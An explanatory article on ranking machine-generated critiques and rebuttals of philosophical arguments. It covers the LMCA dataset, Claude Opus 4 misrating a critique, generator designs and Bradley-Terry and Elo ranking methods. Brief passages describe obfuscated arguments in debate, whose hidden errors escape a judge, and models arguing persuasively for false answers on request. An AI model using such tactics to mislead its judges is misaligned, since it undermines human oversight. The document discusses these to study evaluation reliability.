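# Comparative judgement and ranking of generated arguments and rebuttals

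## What it means to rank generated arguments

Language models can quickly write any number of counter-arguments to almost any text, but the quality varies greatly. Ranking them means ordering them from best to worst, so that a reader can find the good ones without reading the rest. Ranking is most needed on questions that nobody knows how to settle by experiment or proof: those in ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, and many about the risks of advanced AI. To study how well such rankings work, researchers need arguments that qualified people have already judged. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents one such collection, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It contains texts on contentious subjects, arguments against those texts, and experts' ratings of the arguments.

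One of its entries is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Many philosophers since David Hume have held that nobody can do this, because premises that only describe how things are never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The entry offers a supposed counterexample, with characters out of P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
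2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The first premise seems only to describe what a person believes, and the second how reliable her beliefs are.

Two of the counter-arguments in LMCA begin in nearly the same words. Both grant that the argument is valid but deny that it gets from "is" to "ought". According to Critique 1, the fault is in Premise 1, which already contains an "ought", while according to Critique 3 it is in Premise 2. Critique 3 treats "all of Dahlia's beliefs are true" as a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated both critiques on scales from 0 to 1. The table shows their ratings alongside those that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, gave Critique 1. Centrality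 is how much the argument depends on the claims the critique attacks, strength is how far the critique refutes those claims, and correctness is the share of the critique that is true.

| | Critique 1, experts | Critique 1, Claude Opus 4 | Critique 3, experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
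| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Critique 1 fails because reporting a belief is different from sharing it. The word "ought" occurs in Premise 1 only as part of what Dahlia thinks. Someone who holds that nobody has any moral duties can accept Premise 1, just as a historian can record what the Spartans thought about duty. But that person cannot then accept Premise 2, because if all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, and one of them is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, then he ought to marry her. Premise 2 therefore introduces the moral commitment, as Critique 3 claims.

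Claude Opus 4's written reasoning came close to this point. It noted that Premise 1 is grammatically a description, but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". Cooper and colleagues count the 0.9 among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset. They also call it fairly typical of how models fail, which is by giving a wrong verdict after very little reasoning.

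Work outside the dataset supports the experts' verdict. In 1988 the philosopher Toomas Karmo discussed a similar argument: everything Alfie says is true; Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere; therefore everyone ought to be sincere. Karmo credited it to Danny Mond, according to *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (Nelson, 2007). *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (Maitzen, 1998) sets out Karmo's treatment. Karmo conceded that the premise about what Alfie says is not ethical, but held that "everything Alfie says is true" becomes an ethical premise as soon as Alfie has made any ethical assertion. He counted a sentence as ethical if its truth value changes when one ethical standard replaces another. By this test, the claim that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true is ethical, whereas the report of her belief is not, because it stays true under every standard.

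### The parts of the process

The argument about Aunt Dahlia is the *position*, the text that someone wants to argue against. A position can be one sentence or a long essay. A *critique*, or counter-argument, argues against a position, and a *rebuttal* argues against a critique. A short rebuttal defeats Critique 1 by pointing out that Premise 1 only reports a belief. Critique 3 has no such obvious rebuttal. This is relevant to the rating because, under the experts' instructions, a critique that poses a significant problem should not have an extremely obvious response.

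The *generator* is the model that writes the critiques or rebuttals. Since it can write as many as anyone asks for, what comes out is a pool, and a pool can easily hold near-twins like Critiques 1 and 3, which share a target, a conclusion and most of an opening sentence. A reader who skims will have trouble telling them apart. (In the 2025 version of LMCA, models had written 478 of the 951 rated critiques, and people had written or adapted the others.)

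A *judge* then compares or rates the arguments in the pool. The judge may be a human expert, a *prompted judge*, or a *reward model*. A prompted judge is a general language model that has instructions for judging arguments but no training for the task, as Claude Opus 4 was above. Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score outputs, and use it to select a generator's outputs or to train the generator. Any of these judges can make a *pairwise comparison*, which is a judgement of which of two arguments is better by some stated criterion, or give a *rating*, which is a score for one argument on its own. Researchers assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of an expert, whose rating serves as the *reference rating*. Claude Opus 4's rating of Critique 1 differed from the reference rating by at least 0.85.

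The ranking is the order that these verdicts produce, and it can be right even when a rating is wrong. If Claude Opus 4 had rated Critique 3 at 0.95, it would have put the two critiques in the right order despite badly misjudging Critique 1. But if another critique deserves 0.6 and gets 0.6, Critique 1 will rank above it, and a person who has time to read only the top two will spend half of that time on a worthless objection.

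How much such a mistake matters depends on what the ranking is for. One use is to choose what a person reads. While building LMCA, Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques, had their best model judges rate them all, and picked by hand from those the judges rated highly or disagreed on. For this use, the good critiques need to come out near the top, but the order among the bad ones hardly matters.

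A second use is training, in which developers adjust a generator to produce more of what the judge scores highly. An error like the one on Critique 1 does more harm here, because training would reward the generator for every objection that points at the word "ought" in a reported belief.

The third use is to compare models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic, describes how this works for models as writers of arguments. The researchers take a position that already has, say, three rated critiques and ask one model to write a fourth. A second model receives the experts' rating instructions and the three old critiques with their ratings, and rates the new one. They describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate. Testing whether a model can write a strong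 critique requires scores that mean the same thing from one position to the next, because a ranking puts the best critique first even when all of them are poor. Researchers can also compare models as judges, by how closely their ratings match the experts'. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes results of this kind for LMCA, which by August 2026 had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques.

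### Why judge the arguments and not the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues are interested in what they call conceptual questions. Nobody has realistic access to the true answer to these questions or to a widely accepted method for finding it, yet people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. By contrast, a developer can run a program that a model writes, and there is usually a proof to check when a model answers a mathematical question.

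Whether an "ought" can follow from an "is" is a question of this sort. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell lists eighteen authors or pairs of authors who have endorsed or defended some form of the principle that it cannot since 1739, and thirteen who have rejected it in some form. Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe are on both lists. Russell herself offers a proof of one precise version, which includes an exception. Maitzen is among those who reject the principle. He attacks Karmo's definition of an ethical sentence and offers his own derivation. Its first premise is that some ethical sentences are true, and its second is that either no ethical sentence is true or torturing babies for fun is wrong. The conclusion is that torturing babies for fun is wrong. He argues that neither premise is an ethical sentence.

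A judge who scored critiques by whether they reach the right conclusion would have to settle this dispute first. Even then, the scores would not help rank the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument, because both reach the same conclusion. The critiques differ in their reasoning, and three experts agreed almost exactly on how to score the reasoning in each.

Cooper and colleagues base their project on the thesis that, on philosophical issues, arguments are easier to evaluate than bottom-line conclusions, in the sense that the verdicts are less contentious and less subjective. They add that arguments are easier still to evaluate in the context of other arguments and claims, and that judging a single quality, such as centrality, is sometimes easier than judging the whole argument.

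In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory and Bob objects. Bob might say that an act's consequences cannot be all that matters, citing trolley cases, in which people's moral reactions seem to depend on other things too. Or he might say that utilitarianism has problems when utilities are infinite. People can see that both objections are sensible, and that the trolley objection is more central, without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The infinity objection can be made very solid, while the trolley objection will always rely on intuition. But if Alice has said that she is only defending the theory for finite cases, the infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant.

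This thesis needs to be tested, as its proponents recognize, and they admit that it is hard to justify theoretically. They point out that few of the large debates in philosophy have ever ended, but that both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and that textbooks accordingly teach arguments. They also offer the ratings themselves as evidence, and conclude from a test with several raters that judging arguments "can reduce subjectivity substantially but cannot fully eliminate it". Epoch AI similarly describes the benchmark as a domain where people dispute the answers but can still judge the arguments, though this only describes LMCA's purpose and adds no independent evidence.

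The Aunt Dahlia example makes the thesis look stronger than it is. Critique 1 is mistaken about what a sentence commits a speaker to, and a careful reader can find that mistake whatever she thinks of Hume. Other entries are harder to judge. One position in LMCA holds that using IVF to have a deaf child is morally like taking away a newborn's hearing. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which (roughly) an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find such views attractive at first, but there are well-known arguments against them. The critique is fairly strong if the rater goes by first appearances. If she considers the known objections, she has to form an opinion on the disputed theory itself, and judging the argument is then not much easier than judging the conclusion. The same problem arises when a position openly rests on a contentious claim,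 such as that God exists, and the critique simply denies it.

Cooper and colleagues also claim that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions. They offer little support for this beyond the observation that people construct and weigh arguments when they want to reach a conclusion. That seems right, but only up to a point. Critique 3, which the experts rated as close to perfect, refutes one supposed counterexample to Hume's principle, but the principle remains as open as before because the next counterexample may be better. A good ranking helps a reader decide which objections to take seriously, but reaching an answer takes further work.

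### Too many to read, too hard to assess

Generated arguments can outrun their judges in two ways, and different remedies apply to each.

The plainer problem is that an expert who could judge any one of the arguments correctly doesn't have time to judge them all. For a short position and a short critique, LMCA's raters needed about 5 to 15 minutes per rating on average. At ten minutes each, one expert would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to rate a thousand critiques of a single position. Few people have the right training, and the volume of text is likely to grow. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models can do risk-reducing research at the level of human experts, what AI systems produce, alone or with people, "might dwarf unassisted human output".

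The other problem is that the judge may be unable to assess an argument. It may depend on mathematics the judge does not know, or have so many steps that a false one escapes notice. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a version of this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in work on *debate*, a procedure in which models argue opposing sides before a judge who decides. An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find. Cooper and colleagues think the problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included a clarity rating partly in response to it. The rating can only be a partial answer because it measures whether a reader can eventually work out what a critique means. A dense, rigorous proof scores 1, and a dense proof with a subtle mistake presumably would too.

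If an expert lacks only time, she can have a model do most of the judging, then rate a random sample herself to see how often the model was wrong. If she lacks the ability to judge the arguments, this check does not help, because she may make the same mistakes as the model, and comparing their ratings will not reveal them.

In practice, a lack of ability is hard to distinguish from a lack of effort. Claude Opus 4 misjudged Critique 1 despite having its full text, which looks like a lack of ability. But when Cooper and colleagues gave models a few worked examples, the models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some, but not all, mistakes of this kind. So some apparent limits of ability are limits of effort, presumably in people as well as models. The clearest way to measure the limits that remain is to use questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, because only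 then can anyone count the judge's confident wrong verdicts. Philosophy has very few such questions, so most of the evidence on judges facing questions beyond their ability comes from other fields.

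## How counter-arguments and rebuttals are generated

Before anyone can rank critiques, a generator has to write them, and its design affects what the judge will find in the pool. A critique can attack a position in three places: a premise, the inference from premises to conclusion, or the conclusion itself. Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021), in *Argument Undermining*, take this division from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. (Walton calls an attack on the conclusion a "rebuttal", a word that here always means a reply to a critique.)

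The following example is the author's own illustration and does not come from any dataset. The position is:

> The dead cannot experience anything. Only what a person experiences can harm that person. So nobody wrongs a dead man by breaking a promise to him.

A generator might produce these critiques:

- **Attack on a premise:** The second sentence is false. If a man's friends mock him behind his back for years and he never finds out, they have harmed him all the same.
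- **Attack on the inference:** Grant both premises. They show that nothing can harm the dead, but it is possible to wrong people without harming them. A stranger who slips into an empty house, naps on the sofa and leaves no trace has wronged the owner.
- **Attack on the conclusion:** A dying novelist makes a friend promise to publish his last book. After the funeral the friend burns it to save himself the trouble. He has plainly wronged the novelist, so the argument must go wrong somewhere.

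A rebuttal to the first critique could be that friends who mock a man also treat him more coldly and let him down, and he does experience that. Without those effects, it is much less clear that he is worse off.

Writing a rebuttal is like writing a critique, except that the target is the critique and the original position is background. This rebuttal doesn't answer the attack on the inference, because that attack doesn't depend on the premise being false. It doesn't answer the attack on the conclusion either, but that attack doesn't show where the mistake is and only works on readers who share the verdict about the novelist.

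### Early designs, 2021 to 2023

Alshomary and colleagues built a generator that attacks premises. They trained it on posts from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They treated a post's title as the claim, its sentences as the premises, and any sentence that a commenter had quoted in order to dispute it as a weak premise. The system works in two steps:

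1. It takes in a post, and a small language model (BERT) scores every sentence for weakness in light of the title.
2. A second model, based on OpenAI's original GPT, writes a paragraph against the weakest sentence.

The first step, finding a weak sentence to attack, was hard. Commenters had attacked the sentence that BERT ranked as weakest in 50.6% of cases, compared with 42.5% for a randomly chosen sentence. Knowing the right target helped somewhat. When the researchers supplied a sentence that commenters had quoted, annotators preferred the targeted counter to an untargeted one 56% of the time. The complete system averaged only 2.65 out of 5 for correctness, defined as being relevant and disagreeing with the post, compared with 1.81 for an earlier system. Its reply to a defence of income inequality was partly incoherent and included the words "if you are poor but poor you have no incentive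 to live".

Because the top-ranked premise was often the wrong one, Alshomary and colleagues also tried a variant that writes three counters, one against each of the three weakest premises, and keeps the one that shares the most words with its target. This variant ranks generated arguments, although word overlap is a very crude criterion.

Two years later, *Conclusion-based Counter-Argument Generation* (Alshomary and Wachsmuth, 2023) targeted the conclusion instead. People often leave their conclusion unstated, so this system receives only the body of a post and infers the conclusion. To get varied candidates, it picks several concepts mentioned in the post, begins an inferred conclusion with each, and writes a counter-argument to each conclusion. A classifier then estimates whether each sentence of a counter-argument opposes or supports the inferred conclusion. An opposing sentence adds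 the classifier's probability for that label, and a supporting sentence subtracts it. The system averages these values over the sentences and keeps the counter-argument with the highest score. For example, a counter-argument with two opposing sentences at 0.9 and 0.8 and a supporting one at 0.6 scores (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.6) / 3, or about 0.37.

This selection step raised the average opposition to the post's real title from 0.48 to 0.66, but this overstates the improvement because the same classifier selected and scored the counters. Human annotators, who agreed only partly, also ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4. By majority vote, the new system had an average rank of 2.26. A simpler pipeline that used the same selection step but trained its two writing models separately averaged 2.31, and a system with neither an inferred conclusion nor selection averaged 2.54. Much of the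 improvement therefore seems to come from choosing well among candidates. But selection needs varied candidates. A fourth system also used selection and came last, at 2.72. Alshomary and Wachsmuth attribute this partly to a lack of variety, because the system wrote all its counters from a single inferred conclusion.

The third design, Arg-LlaMA, writes a single-sentence counter-argument. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Argue with Me Tersely*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on general instructions and on 2,772 instructions about argument, such as pointing out a logical error. The model then receives the same statement several times, each time with a template for a different kind of mistake: factual error, logical fallacy or confirmation bias. For each template, it identifies the mistake and writes a counter-argument. A filter trained on annotators' choices then picks one. The same filter also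 serves as an evaluation metric, under the name Arg-Judge. Human judges put Arg-LlaMA's sentence first in 62% of cases, compared with 27% for LLaMA-7B trained only on general instructions and 10% for plain LLaMA. Replacing the filter with a random pick made the results worse.

Each of these systems discards most of the candidates before ranking begins, and a good critique lost at that stage cannot be recovered by ranking. For example, the attack on the inference above opens with "Grant both premises". A classifier that scores each sentence for opposition would probably score that sentence lower than a flat denial, even though the concession is what makes the critique hard to answer.

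### Retrieval and prompting since 2025

General-purpose models can now write a fluent counter-argument from a one-line request. Designers have shifted their focus to what the model should read first and whether it should work in stages.

In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025) had the system look for evidence before writing a counter-argument. Given an argument, the system generates five queries that challenge the main claims and submits them to a web search, which returns about 5,500 words on average. The model then reads the argument and the search results and writes a counter-argument of at most three sentences. They tested Command R+ (104 billion parameters) and the much smaller Mistral-7B, each with and without the search. Human raters ranked the two versions that used the search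 highest overall.

The retrieved evidence mattered less than this suggests. Judging by sentence similarity, Command R+ used it in 82% of its counters and Mistral-7B in 51%. Even without search, Command R+ was among the top scorers for factuality, and raters often found its more general replies more plausible than fact-based ones. Raters ranked the human-written counters last, but these were forum comments that a model had cut from about 30 sentences to a few and the researchers had then edited, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well people argue.

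Yeginbergen and colleagues also removed philosophical topics from their data, partly because models tended to answer them with safe generalities. A web search on a philosophical topic such as promises to the dead would mostly return other people's arguments. Those could help a generator, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

Extra context can also come from the dataset itself. *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (2025) reports higher scores on standard metrics when the prompt included descriptions of each tweet's labels, in tests with large and small models.

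Whether to work in stages is the subject of Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, who compared seven methods on 100 debate topics. The baseline simply asks for a brief counter-argument. The other six come from three strategies:

- **Full:** List the stated and unstated premises, choose one to attack by set criteria, and write the counter. The premise should be important to the argument and not too well defended.
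- **Targeted:** Choose among the stated premises only, by the same criteria.
- **Basic:** Choose among the stated premises with no criteria.

Each strategy has a multi-step version, with a separate prompt for each stage, and a one-step version that puts all the instructions into one prompt. Three models from 2024 generated the counter-arguments, and GPT-4o compared them. The table shows how often the one-step version won.

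| Strategy | More critical premise | More implicit premise | Stronger overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 61% | 73% | 65% |
| Targeted | 68% | 75% | 56% |
| Basic | 68% | 78% | 49% |

One-step prompting did better than multi-step prompting in every comparison except on overall strength for the basic strategy, where the two versions were about level. The plain request also beat all three multi-step methods on overall strength. The full strategy was the only one-step method that clearly beat the plain request.

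Ozaki and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a model has learned claims together with the usual replies to them, and splitting the task may lose that association. Second, an error in an early stage, such as a premise the model has made up, carries over into later stages. Third, choosing which premise to attack is difficult. In the group's earlier work, debate experts endorsed only 79% of the premises GPT-4 chose. The experiment did not test these explanations separately, and its results suggest a fourth, that GPT-4o may simply have preferred counters that gave more reasons. In a human check of 40 samples, 87% of the counters from the plain request gave several reasons, compared with 47% to 74% for the multi-step methods.

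The human evidence is also limited, because debate experts rated only 40 samples, which covered the multi-step methods and the plain request. The experts also ranked the plain request first, but the advantage of one-step over multi-step prompting rests on GPT-4o's judgements. Newer models that reason at length before answering may close the gap, since they can work through the stages within a single prompt.

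### How good the output is

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, April 2026) provides a more recent human evaluation. Four open-weight models wrote counters to 50 arguments from r/changemyview, each with supporting evidence and key phrases. Each model had two versions, one fine-tuned on this task and one on the benchmark's other argumentation tasks. Three crowdworkers rated the 400 counters from 1 to 5 on argumentativeness (whether the text is an argument at all), countering (whether it takes the opposite side) and relevance (whether it covers the supplied evidence and key phrases). In each cell, the first number is for training on the task itself and the second for training on the other tasks.

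| Model | Argumentativeness | Countering | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-22b | 3.49 / 2.68 | 3.49 / 2.81 | 2.67 / 2.22 |
| Qwen3-32b | 3.23 / 2.51 | 3.19 / 2.74 | 2.65 / 2.09 |
| Mistral-7b | 3.12 / 2.46 | 3.12 / 2.75 | 2.53 / 2.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2.25 / 2.13 | 2.47 / 2.43 | 1.98 / 2.03 |

These scores are low. Without training on the task, no model reached the midpoint of the scale even for taking the opposite side. But the largest model here has 32 billion parameters, and Ajjour and colleagues included no frontier model in the human evaluation. The low relevance scores also don't necessarily mean the counter-arguments were poor, because a strong objection that ignored the supplied evidence would score badly on that measure.

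### What the pool does to the ranking

Better generators make some defects rarer, but a judge still has to deal with whatever is in the pool.

Near-duplicates are probably the most common problem. A model asked for fifty critiques of the argument about promises may well write the objection about mocking friends ten times, changing only the example, say to an unfaithful wife or a slandered colleague. If that objection is good, the copies fill the top of the ranking, and a reader finds only one objection in ten texts. Repetition also makes it more likely that some copy of an objection will be overrated by chance. If a judge's errors on ten equally good copies are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring copy will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and will tend to beat an equally good objection that the model wrote only once. In practice a judge will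 make similar errors on similar texts, so the effect is smaller.

A generated critique can also support the claim it is meant to oppose. One post in Alshomary and Wachsmuth's data claims that artificial general intelligence does not need to be conscious. The simplest baseline generated the reply "I don't think that AGI needs to have a subjective experience", which agrees with the post. If the judge is told only to pick the better-argued text, a reply like this can outrank a clumsy but real objection.

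Invented material is harder to spot. A model can make up a statistic or a premise. Ozaki and colleagues warn that models sometimes attack claims that the original argument never implied, and a judge who has not reread a long argument may mistake such a critique for a strong one. Fluent writing does not show that a critique is sound, because models can argue for false claims on request. *Who Flips?* (2026) gives a model a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and tells it to make the strongest possible case for that answer and dismantle the other options.

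A critique can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a model writes that the argument about promises is invalid because nothing ever follows from a negative premise. The argument is invalid, but conclusions can follow from negative premises, including, in this case, that nothing can harm the dead. The real fault is the jump from "not harmed" to "not wronged". A judge who already knows this may see the correct verdict and supply the missing reason herself. The critique then ranks above one that nearly identified the fault, and if developers train on the ranking, they reward bad logic.

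Finally, models have recognisable stylistic habits. On highly controversial topics, Yeginbergen and colleagues' models often began by acknowledging the other side, even when the prompt told them not to, and these replies got better ratings than ones that went straight to the facts. Some of this would count against a critique under Cooper and colleagues' LMCA, which includes a rating for "dead weight", the share of a text that has nothing to do with criticising the position. The habit hardly affects the ranking if every critique in the pool opens this way, but in a pool with both human and model authors, a judge who likes such openings will move the model-written critiques up as a group, regardless of how good their arguments are.

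## Turning comparisons and rebuttals into a ranking

Suppose a generator has written a hundred critiques of the argument about promises to the dead, and judges have compared some of them in pairs. Many pairs will have no verdict, and some verdicts will conflict. The usual way to rank items from such results goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that every item has a fixed place on a scale, but that the impression it makes on a person varies from one occasion to the next. A judge who compares two critiques picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. How often one critique beats another then shows how far apart they are on the scale, so a critique that wins 95% of the time is much further ahead of its rival than one that wins 55% of the time.

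Thurstone assumed that impressions follow a normal distribution. Much later work uses a simpler model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each item a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

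> P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

So a critique with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. Only the ratio matters, because doubling every strength leaves all the chances as they were. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write the same formula with the logarithm of each strength. In that form the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two numbers, which makes the model a kind of logistic regression. (Developers also use the formula to train reward models.)

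Take the three critiques of the argument about promises. A is the attack on the inference, with the stranger who naps on the sofa. B is the attack on the premise, with the friends who mock a man behind his back. C is the attack on the conclusion, with the dying novelist. Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to these results:

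> L = [*a*/(*a*+*b*)]⁸ × [*b*/(*a*+*b*)]² × [*b*/(*b*+*c*)]⁷ × [*c*/(*b*+*c*)]³

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that maximize L. The product of the first two factors is largest when A's chance of beating B is 0.8, so *a* is 4 times *b*. The product of the last two is largest when B's chance of beating C is 0.7, so *b* is 7/3 times *c*. If *c* is 1, then *b* is 2.33 and *a* is 9.33, and A's chance of beating C is 9.33/10.33, or about 90%. The model can rank a large pool from a small share of the possible pairs because it predicts results for pairs that nobody compared, such as A and C.

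### When the verdicts do not fit one scale

Suppose the judges do compare A with C, and A wins only 5 of 10. If the strengths above were exactly right, A would do this badly about once in 700 times. But those strengths are only rough estimates, because they come from ten comparisons per pair. Refitting the model to all thirty results gives A a 63% chance against B, B a 53% chance against C, and A a 67% chance against C, compared with the judges' actual figures of 80%, 70% and 50%. If the thirty results are independent, a likelihood-ratio test gives about a 6% probability of a misfit at least this large. That is suspicious but could be luck. With a hundred comparisons per pair, the same percentages would be strong evidence that the model doesn't fit.

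If the pattern is real, the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for these critiques, and so is any model that places them on one scale and lets the chance of winning depend on the distance between them. Fang and colleagues point out that all such models imply strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates, which here is 80%. A cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, would be an even more extreme failure, because C would beat A more than half the time. The Bradley-Terry model has too few adjustable numbers to represent these patterns. For 100 items it has 99, while the table of pairwise chances has 4,950.

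Such results do not require any judge to be confused. Suppose there are ten judges with three different criteria:

- Five go by how precisely a critique locates the mistake. They order the critiques A, B, C.
- Three go by how hard the example is to resist. They order them C, A, B.
- Two want a critique to contradict something the argument says. A begins by granting both premises, so they order them B, C, A.

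Eight of these judges prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer A to C. Each judge is consistent, but their combined preferences form the pattern that the model cannot fit.

Counting wins still gives a ranking of the critiques, with A winning 13 out of 20, B 9 and C 8. Counting is simple and robust, as Fang and colleagues note, though it ignores indirect evidence, such as which other critiques beat the ones that A beat. But the order here depends on how many judges of each kind happened to take part, and with more judges of the second kind, C would come first.

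One remedy is a mixture model, which assumes several hidden groups of judges and estimates separate strengths for each. Fang and colleagues describe these models as "notoriously difficult to analyze". A simpler remedy is to ask about one criterion at a time. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) did this with 1,271 arguments from debate websites. Crowdworkers made 41,859 comparisons in all, judging logical quality (how well the argument holds together), rhetorical quality (how persuasive it is) and dialectical quality (what it contributes to the discussion). The researchers then treated the three scores as coordinates of a vector and used its length as the overall score. Someone still has to choose how to combine the criteria, but the choice is now explicit.

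### Ties, unbeaten critiques and Elo ratings

Judges often cannot say which of two arguments is better. Gienapp and colleagues handle this with a version of the model that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed in 1967. It adds a number θ, which is 1 if judges can always tell two items apart and larger if they cannot:

> P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + θ*b*)
>
> P(tie) = *ab*(θ² − 1) / [(*a* + θ*b*)(θ*a* + *b*)]

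When θ is 2, two equally strong critiques tie a third of the time, while A and C, whose strengths are 9.33 and 1, tie only 13% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that two critiques are close in strength.

There are cruder ways to handle ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) counted every tie as two comparisons, with one win each way, which gives a tie twice the weight of a clear verdict. Counting half a win for each side would avoid that. The study tested how well comparisons by models reproduce the human ranking of Gienapp and colleagues' arguments, and the best model's correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.48. Researchers can also forbid ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) made annotators choose between two answers from a chatbot, unless both were useless, so that they would look harder for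 small differences. The annotators' disagreements still cancelled out in 22% of cases, which left no overall preference.

If a critique has won all its comparisons, no finite strength fits best, because the likelihood keeps rising as its strength rises. Gienapp and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary argument of fixed strength and giving every real argument one win and one loss against it. This also links groups of arguments that no judge has compared with each other. Without some link, the groups' relative strengths can't be estimated from the data.

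Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, rest on the same formula with a different scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so A's odds of 9.33 to 1 against C correspond to a lead of 388 points. The difference lies in the method of estimation. After each comparison,

> new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the steps. Suppose *K* is 32 and a critique rated 1,700 meets one rated 1,500. Its expected result is 0.76, so it gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

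Elo ratings are quick to compute and always up to date, but they depend on the order of the comparisons and give recent results more weight. That makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but not for critiques, which stay the same. Once all the comparisons are done, there is little reason to use Elo instead of fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once.

### How many comparisons it takes

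A hundred critiques form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. At ten minutes per comparison, judging each pair once would take one expert 825 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

Sorting needs far fewer comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, orders 100 items with at most 573, because it never compares two items whose order already follows from earlier verdicts. But it also never revisits a verdict, so if the better critique wins only 80% of the time, many verdicts will be wrong and stay uncorrected. Knockout tournaments have the same weakness. They find a winner in 99 comparisons, but a critique with an 80% chance of winning each of seven rounds wins them all only 21% of the time.

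Sampling designs keep some redundancy. Gienapp and colleagues divide the arguments into groups arranged in a ring. Judges compare each argument with all the others in its own group and the two neighbouring groups. With *n* arguments in *k* groups, this takes 3*n*²/(2*k*) − *n*/2 comparisons. For 100 critiques in 20 groups of five, that is 700 comparisons, and each critique appears in 14 of them.

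They tested the design on an existing collection, using twenty topics of 32 arguments each. Five people had judged each of the 496 pairs in a topic, giving 2,480 judgements per topic. The researchers fitted the model to a sample of these and compared its scores with those from the full set. The correlation was 0.82 with 176 judgements and 0.92 with 368. They report needing up to 93% fewer judgements, but that is relative to judging every pair five times. Compared with judging each pair once, 176 judgements is 65% fewer. The correlations are also somewhat inflated, because the sampled judgements were part of the full set. Still, the results suggest that comparing more pairs is better than getting several opinions on the same pair. With the 368-pair design, collecting five judgements per pair raised the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.99 and required five times as many judgements.

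Another way to save time is to have a judge rank several critiques at once, since a ranking of five contains ten pairwise verdicts. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such data. It treats the judge as choosing the best item first, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to strength. The model works badly when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose a judge finds the sofa critique and the novelist critique equally strong, and the list contains ten versions of the first and one of the second. Under the model, the novelist critique has a 1 in 11 chance of coming first, but a judge who treats the ten versions as one option would choose it about half the time.

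### Reliability, and how adaptive pairing inflates it

Most of what researchers know about running such comparisons on written work comes from education, where teachers compare pupils' essays in pairs and a statistical model turns their verdicts into scores. The field calls this comparative judgement. Its usual measure of quality is *scale separation reliability*, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the essays and not noise:

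> reliability = (*V* − *E*) / *V*

*V* is the variance of the estimated scores, and *E* is the average of their squared standard errors. If *V* is 2.0 and *E* is 0.5, the reliability is 0.75.

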